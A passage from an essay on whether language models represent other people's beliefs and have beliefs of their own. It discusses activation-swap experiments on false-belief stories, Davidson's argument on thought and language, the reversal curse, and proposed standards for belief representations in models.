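The answers before the swap are informative, and the swap shows whether they depend on the stored IDs. A model that said "Box 1" only because it recognised a textbook puzzle about names might not change its answer after the swap. The experimenters would also need a control story with two separate toys, where the swap should change the answer for both women. If it didn't, the swap probably failed to move the ID.

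A second swap would test for the further step. The experimenters could take the activations from the sentence in which Ruth watches the toy turn inside out and copy them into a run in which she doesn't see this. If the model's answer about Ruth moved from Box 1 to Box 2, that answer would depend on whether she knows that the carrot is the bunny, which neither shortcut takes into account.

These experiments would need a capable model. When Prakash and colleagues added a third character, container and drink, none of their three models could consistently handle statements about who sees whom. The experiments would also have to include wrong answers. Prakash and colleagues analysed only correct answers, so their results don't show what went wrong in the other cases. If a model answers that Ruth will look in Box 2, we would want to run the swap on that wrong answer to see whether the model had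 one record for the toy or had lost track of the story.

### What the model does with a record

Even a complete account of the stored records would not show whether the model represents beliefs as such. The entry "Ruth, carrot, Box 1" could belong to Lucky, who lacks the full concept of belief, or to someone who has that concept and can do more with the entry than predict where Ruth will go.

*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* uses stories which state that Anna believes a cup is blue and that it is really red. The part of the activations that controls which colour the model reports for Anna also controls, almost as strongly, which colour it reports for the real cup. This part, the value slot, therefore does not determine whether a colour belongs to Anna's belief or to reality. A separate part, the router, selects between the two when the model reaches the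 question. When the researchers copied a router from a story about someone's belief into a question that the model would have answered with the real colour, the model always gave the believed colour. Removing the router from OLMo-2-7B reduced its score on belief questions from 95.6% to zero.

The model separates belief from reality at the question, but someone who examined only the value slot would conclude that it does not. In another of the models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a probe on the colour words distinguished with perfect accuracy between colours from the sentence about belief and colours from the one about reality. The model did not use this information at the value slot to select an answer, which is a good reason not to infer a model's method from a probe alone.

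The router rules out a method that has only one record of the world, like the one that memo-junior attributes to 3-year-olds. But it doesn't show that the model has the concept of belief. Lucky also has to choose between Sally's entry and the toy's real location, so a program that used her method would need something like the router.

Better evidence would come from changing one stored belief and seeing how much else changes. For example, a test could check whether a swap that makes the model expect Ruth to look in Box 2 also changes its predictions of what she will say, what will surprise her, and what Vera will expect her to do. Two results offer a little evidence on this. When Zhu and colleagues steered Mistral along a direction they had found with belief questions, its score at predicting actions from false beliefs also rose, from 30% to 40%. In preliminary tests on single models, the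 value slot that held a character's belief was also used for beliefs about beliefs, which Lucky can't record, and a separate router selected them. But the model only had to name a colour in those tests, so they don't show whether it could use such a belief to predict what anyone would do.

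## Would passing such tests show that a model has beliefs of its own?

The stories about Ruth and Vera test whether a model represents their beliefs. Whether the model has beliefs of its own is a separate question, and the tests could bear on it in two ways. The first relies on the American philosopher Donald Davidson's argument that only a creature with the concept of belief can have beliefs. If he is right, a test for the concept is also a test for something every believer needs. The second applies the identity test to what the model itself has learned instead of to Ruth's beliefs.

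### Davidson's argument

Davidson defended the claim in "Thought and Talk" (1975) and "Rational Animals" (1982). *Racionalne životinje*, a translation of the second essay, discusses a dog that chases a cat towards an oak. At the last moment the cat swerves up a maple, but the dog doesn't see this and barks up the oak. The philosopher Norman Malcolm thought we could safely say that the dog thinks the cat went up that oak. But the oak is also the oldest tree in sight, and Davidson asks whether the dog thinks the cat went up the oldest tree. Lois can tell us that she doesn't think Clark Kent is Superman, but it is hard to see what the dog could do to settle the matter. Thinking of something as a tree also requires many other beliefs, such as that trees grow and need water, and we have no idea how to find out whether a dog has them.

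Davidson grants that this shows only that there probably can't be much thought without language. His main argument has three steps:

1. A creature with any propositional attitude has beliefs.
2. A creature with beliefs has the concept of belief.
3. A creature with the concept of belief has a language.

It follows that a creature without a language has no propositional attitudes. Davidson supports the second step with an example about surprise. He believes there is a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and finds no coin. To be surprised, and not merely startled, he has to notice that his belief was false, so he needs some grasp of the difference between how things are and how he took them to be. Couto (2022), in *Can There be Thought Without Words?*, explains that this grasp is what Davidson means by the concept of belief. Davidson thinks a creature can get the idea of being wrong only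 by comparing its own responses to an object with someone else's, and that this takes language.

The third step is no obstacle for a machine that produces language. In "Rational Animals", Davidson leaves open whether computers fail to be rational only because of how they come into being.

### Believers without the concept

Roskies, in *Davidson's Master Argument*, objects that the argument fails whichever way we understand "the concept of belief". If it means what children need to pass the false-belief task, the second step is false, because most two- and three-year-olds fail the task, yet they say things like "I think the ball is under the bed" and hardly anyone doubts that they have beliefs. If the infant experiments show that children have the concept much earlier, the third step is false instead, because infants don't speak. The failed replications of those experiments make it harder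 to tell which step is false, but one of them still is.

The concept might instead be only a grasp of the difference between how things are and how one takes them to be. Karen Wynn showed infants as young as five months two toys going behind a screen, and they looked longer when the screen came down to reveal only one. Roskies takes this to be surprise without language, which again refutes the third step. It doesn't refute the second step, which is the one that matters for language models. She replies to that step that nobody has given a clear argument that believers must be able to think about their own beliefs. If anything, a creature has to be able to believe things before it can have beliefs about its beliefs.

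Longer looking shows that what the infant saw didn't match what it expected, but not that the infant noticed it had been wrong, so it may not be surprise in Davidson's sense. When developers train a language model, a program measures how unlikely the model had made the actual next word and adjusts the model accordingly. Information theorists call this quantity surprisal, but few people would take it as evidence that the model knows it made a mistake.

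Couto gives the best reply on Davidson's behalf, arguing that he never meant to deny that animals think, only that we could confirm it. Davidson imagines an observer who explains the path of a heat-seeking missile by saying it wants to destroy a plane. The observer can use this explanation to predict what the missile will do, but the explanation is false. Explaining a dog's behaviour by its beliefs is useful in the same way, and we usually have nothing better, but its usefulness doesn't show that the dog has beliefs. Even when adult vervet monkeys seem to correct a young one's mistaken alarm calls, we can't tell whether the young monkey recognises an error or just changes its behaviour.

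This fits "Thought and Talk", where Davidson says he has offered "not an argument, but a proposal, and a proposal we need not accept". It fits "Rational Animals" less well, because he says in a note there that he is arguing that only creatures with language can think. Still, doubting that creatures without language can think is easier to defend than denying it, because a baby with beliefs it can't express would refute the denial but not the doubt.

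### What a pass or a failure would show

| Result on the stories about Ruth and Vera | If believers need the concept of belief | If they don't |
|---|---|---|
| The model predicts both women correctly in many stories | it probably meets one condition for having beliefs | its own beliefs remain an open question |
| The model makes the errors of a shortcut | some evidence that it has no beliefs | no evidence, just as a 3-year-old's errors are no evidence that she has no beliefs |

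Even if Davidson is right, failing such a test is weak evidence that a model lacks beliefs. A model that makes mistakes only about identity may still grasp that people can be wrong about where things are, which might be enough for having the concept of belief in his undemanding sense. But his question about the oldest tree suggests that he would also expect a believer to think of things in one way and not another.

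Passing such a test would not by itself show that a model has beliefs. Davidson describes having the concept of belief as having a belief about a belief, so anyone who has the concept has at least one belief. But a correct answer about Ruth shows at most that the model has some internal record of what she believes. To credit the model with the concept in Davidson's sense, we would already have to know that this record is a belief. We can use his argument to work out what a believer must be able to do, but we need another way to find out whether the model has beliefs.

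### Applying the test to the model's own information

Lois can reasonably believe that Superman can fly without believing that Clark Kent can, because she doesn't know they are the same man. Once she accepts that they are, she should conclude that Clark Kent can fly. If she still thought he couldn't, she would be failing to combine two of her beliefs. Keeping the two names separate is therefore a sign of belief until she learns that they refer to one man, after which it is a defect.

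We can look for this pattern in a model. Suppose it has learned that Daphne Barrington, an invented person, keeps bees, and we ask it whether the director of the film *A Journey Through Time* keeps bees.

| What the model has learned | It gives no answer about the director | It answers that the director keeps bees |
|---|---|---|
| nothing that connects Daphne with the director | what we would expect of a believer | it guessed, or had connected them already |
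| that Daphne is the director | a defect | what we would expect of a believer |

A stored list of sentences would also give no answer in the first row, since "Daphne" and "the director" are different words. A name-based record of Ruth's beliefs has the same weakness. The evidence for belief is that the model's answer changes when it learns that Daphne is the director. A good test would add a version that mentions both names but says they belong to different people, in case the model carries facts over whenever two names appear together.

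### The reversal curse

The test assumes that a model can learn that Daphne is the director and then use this fact whether it is asked about Daphne or about the director. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that the models of the time often couldn't. They further trained GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, on short sentences about invented celebrities. Some sentences put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and others, about different people, put the description first. Each description fits only one person, so the sentences state identities, as *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) points out. The researchers used 30 facts of each type, each in 30 wordings, and then asked the model new questions in both orders.

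| Where the largest GPT-3 got the fact | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| training, description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| training, name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| the prompt, either order | not reported | 100% |

After training on sentences with the name first, the model gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one when asked who fitted the description. Meta's Llama 1 and smaller versions of GPT-3 did no better. Including other facts in both orders didn't help, nor did increasing the training set to 40,000 sentences.

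Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 about the parents of 1,000 real celebrities. It could name a celebrity's parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, 79% of the time. Given the parent and asked for the child, it succeeded only 33% of the time, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as success. This evidence is less direct, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4 was trained on, and its developers may have trained it not to reveal information about private people. Llama 1 models without such training were also better at naming the parent than the child.

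Their tentative explanation is that training on "A is B" teaches a model to predict B after A. This stores information about B with A, but doesn't necessarily store information about A with B. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) supports the idea that the training objective matters. GLM, a model trained to fill gaps in text, scored about 80% on a reversed task on which Llama scored 0%. A new training method raised Llama's score by about 70 percentage points.

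*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the problem remains even after training on trillions of words and word pieces, because texts mention most things rarely and so may state a fact in only one order. The paper's remedy is to train on every text twice, forwards and backwards, while keeping chosen phrases such as names intact. Models trained this way did far better on reversed questions. It's unclear whether these models had learned one fact that works in both directions or two separate links, one from Daphne to the director and one from the director to Daphne. A carry-over test could help, since a model with only the two links might still not apply a new fact about Daphne to the director.

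These results concern facts learned in training, and a model may treat what it reads in a prompt quite differently. When Berglund and colleagues put the sentence in the prompt, GPT-3 reversed the fact perfectly. The prompt also included three worked examples, and GPT-3 only had to copy a name or a description from it, so this is modest evidence that it understood the identity. But it shows that the failure isn't a general inability to recognize that "A is B" and "B is A" mean the same thing.

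For facts from training, the reversal curse implies that carry-over should work better in one direction than in the other. Suppose a model has learned, in separate sentences, that Daphne is the director, that Daphne keeps bees and that the director lives in Oslo. Asked where Daphne lives, it can go from Daphne to the director and then to Oslo, using each fact in the order it learned it. Asked whether the director keeps bees, it has to go from the director back to Daphne, which GPT-3 couldn't do. Such a model accepts that Daphne is the director if we ask about Daphne but not if we ask about the director, so it has no single place in the table.

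People also find it harder to recall things backwards, such as the alphabet. Someone who can't recall who directed a film may still have the belief and recognise the name at once. GPT-3 did worse than that, because it was no more likely to give the right name than a random one, and Berglund and colleagues know of no effect this stark in people. They also warn that a model learns to predict what people write, so it could have worked out the reverse fact without showing this in its answers. The result still counts against saying that GPT-3 had stored a belief that Daphne and the director are the same person, whatever it could do with a prompt.

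An experiment could separate the two sources by teaching the model about Daphne's bees in training and stating in the prompt that she is the director. If the model then connected the bees to the director, its difficulty would be in retrieving the identity, not in using it.

### Criteria for belief in a model

The carry-over test covers only one feature of belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four requirements, each a matter of degree, for counting something inside a model as a belief.

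- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right about matters on which we would expect the model to have true beliefs.
- **Coherence:** it is consistent, works for combinations of sentences, and doesn't change when someone rephrases a sentence without changing its meaning.
- **Uniformity:** it takes the same form across different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- **Use:** the model relies on it to decide what to write.

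They argue that none of these is enough alone. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained probes that distinguished true statements from false ones with high accuracy. When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had apparently detected something that correlated with truth only in the original sentences.

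A test of coherence should take into account which identities the model accepts. Someone who doesn't know that Daphne is the director can coherently believe "Daphne keeps bees" and doubt "the director keeps bees". A test that demanded equal confidence in both would also count Lois Lane as incoherent for believing different things about Superman and Clark Kent, though she doesn't know they are the same person. But anyone who understands the words should give the same answer to "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". The same is true of "Daphne is the director" and "the director is Daphne", so a model that accepts one but not the other is incoherent.

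Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how a model's beliefs should cohere over time. An ordinary model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next, though it can take in new information during one. A model that carried facts over only when the identity was in the prompt might therefore have a belief about Daphne that lasted as long as the conversation.

### If models only pass on what people wrote

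Some philosophers would not accept even a perfect result as evidence of belief. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) examines the view that a model is a technology for passing on what people have written, like a library or a photocopier. An actual library would fail the carry-over test, because a book that reveals who Superman is does not change the other books on the shelf, but a model that passes may still fit this view. Lederman and Mahowald show that a system can produce new, meaningful sentences by reproducing patterns from human writing. Writers usually treat two names as interchangeable once they have said that both belong to one person, so a model could learn to reproduce this pattern too.

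Lederman and Mahowald think the library view has more trouble when a model seems to invent a name for something new, since the name can't get its reference from earlier texts. On interpretationism, which Davidson also held, a system has beliefs if and only if crediting it with them explains its behaviour well. They conclude that such names are evidence of beliefs for anyone who gives interpretationism some credence. By the same reasoning, it is also evidence of beliefs if a model carries facts over from one name to another only when it has learned that both refer to the same thing, as long as copied habits don't explain this equally well.

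Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words need a speaker's intentions to have a meaning. For example, a speaker who says that a bat is stuck in the window means the animal or the sports equipment depending on what she intends. They argue that models have no such intentions because of how they are trained and how they process information. If they are right, a model that produces the sentence "the director keeps bees" hasn't said anything about anyone. Herrmann and Levinstein would reply that we can't infer how a system works from what it was trained to do. Evolution selected people for reproduction, yet they track the truth about many things.

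A model's words could refer without the model having beliefs. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, describe Luke, whose only information about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano is a false sentence crediting him with a proof by Kurt Gödel. When Luke repeats it, he still says something false about Peano, because the name's history leads back to Peano. A model's words might refer in the same way, although Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved it. Two names in a model's output could then refer to the same person even if the model had never connected them, so showing that a model's words refer can't replace the carry-over test.

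Whether a model has beliefs matters for judging its honesty, because a lie is a statement that conflicts with what the speaker believes. If GPT-4 names Tom Cruise's mother and then says it doesn't know who her son is, it is lying only if it has a belief about who her son is, and the reversal curse suggests that it may not have one.
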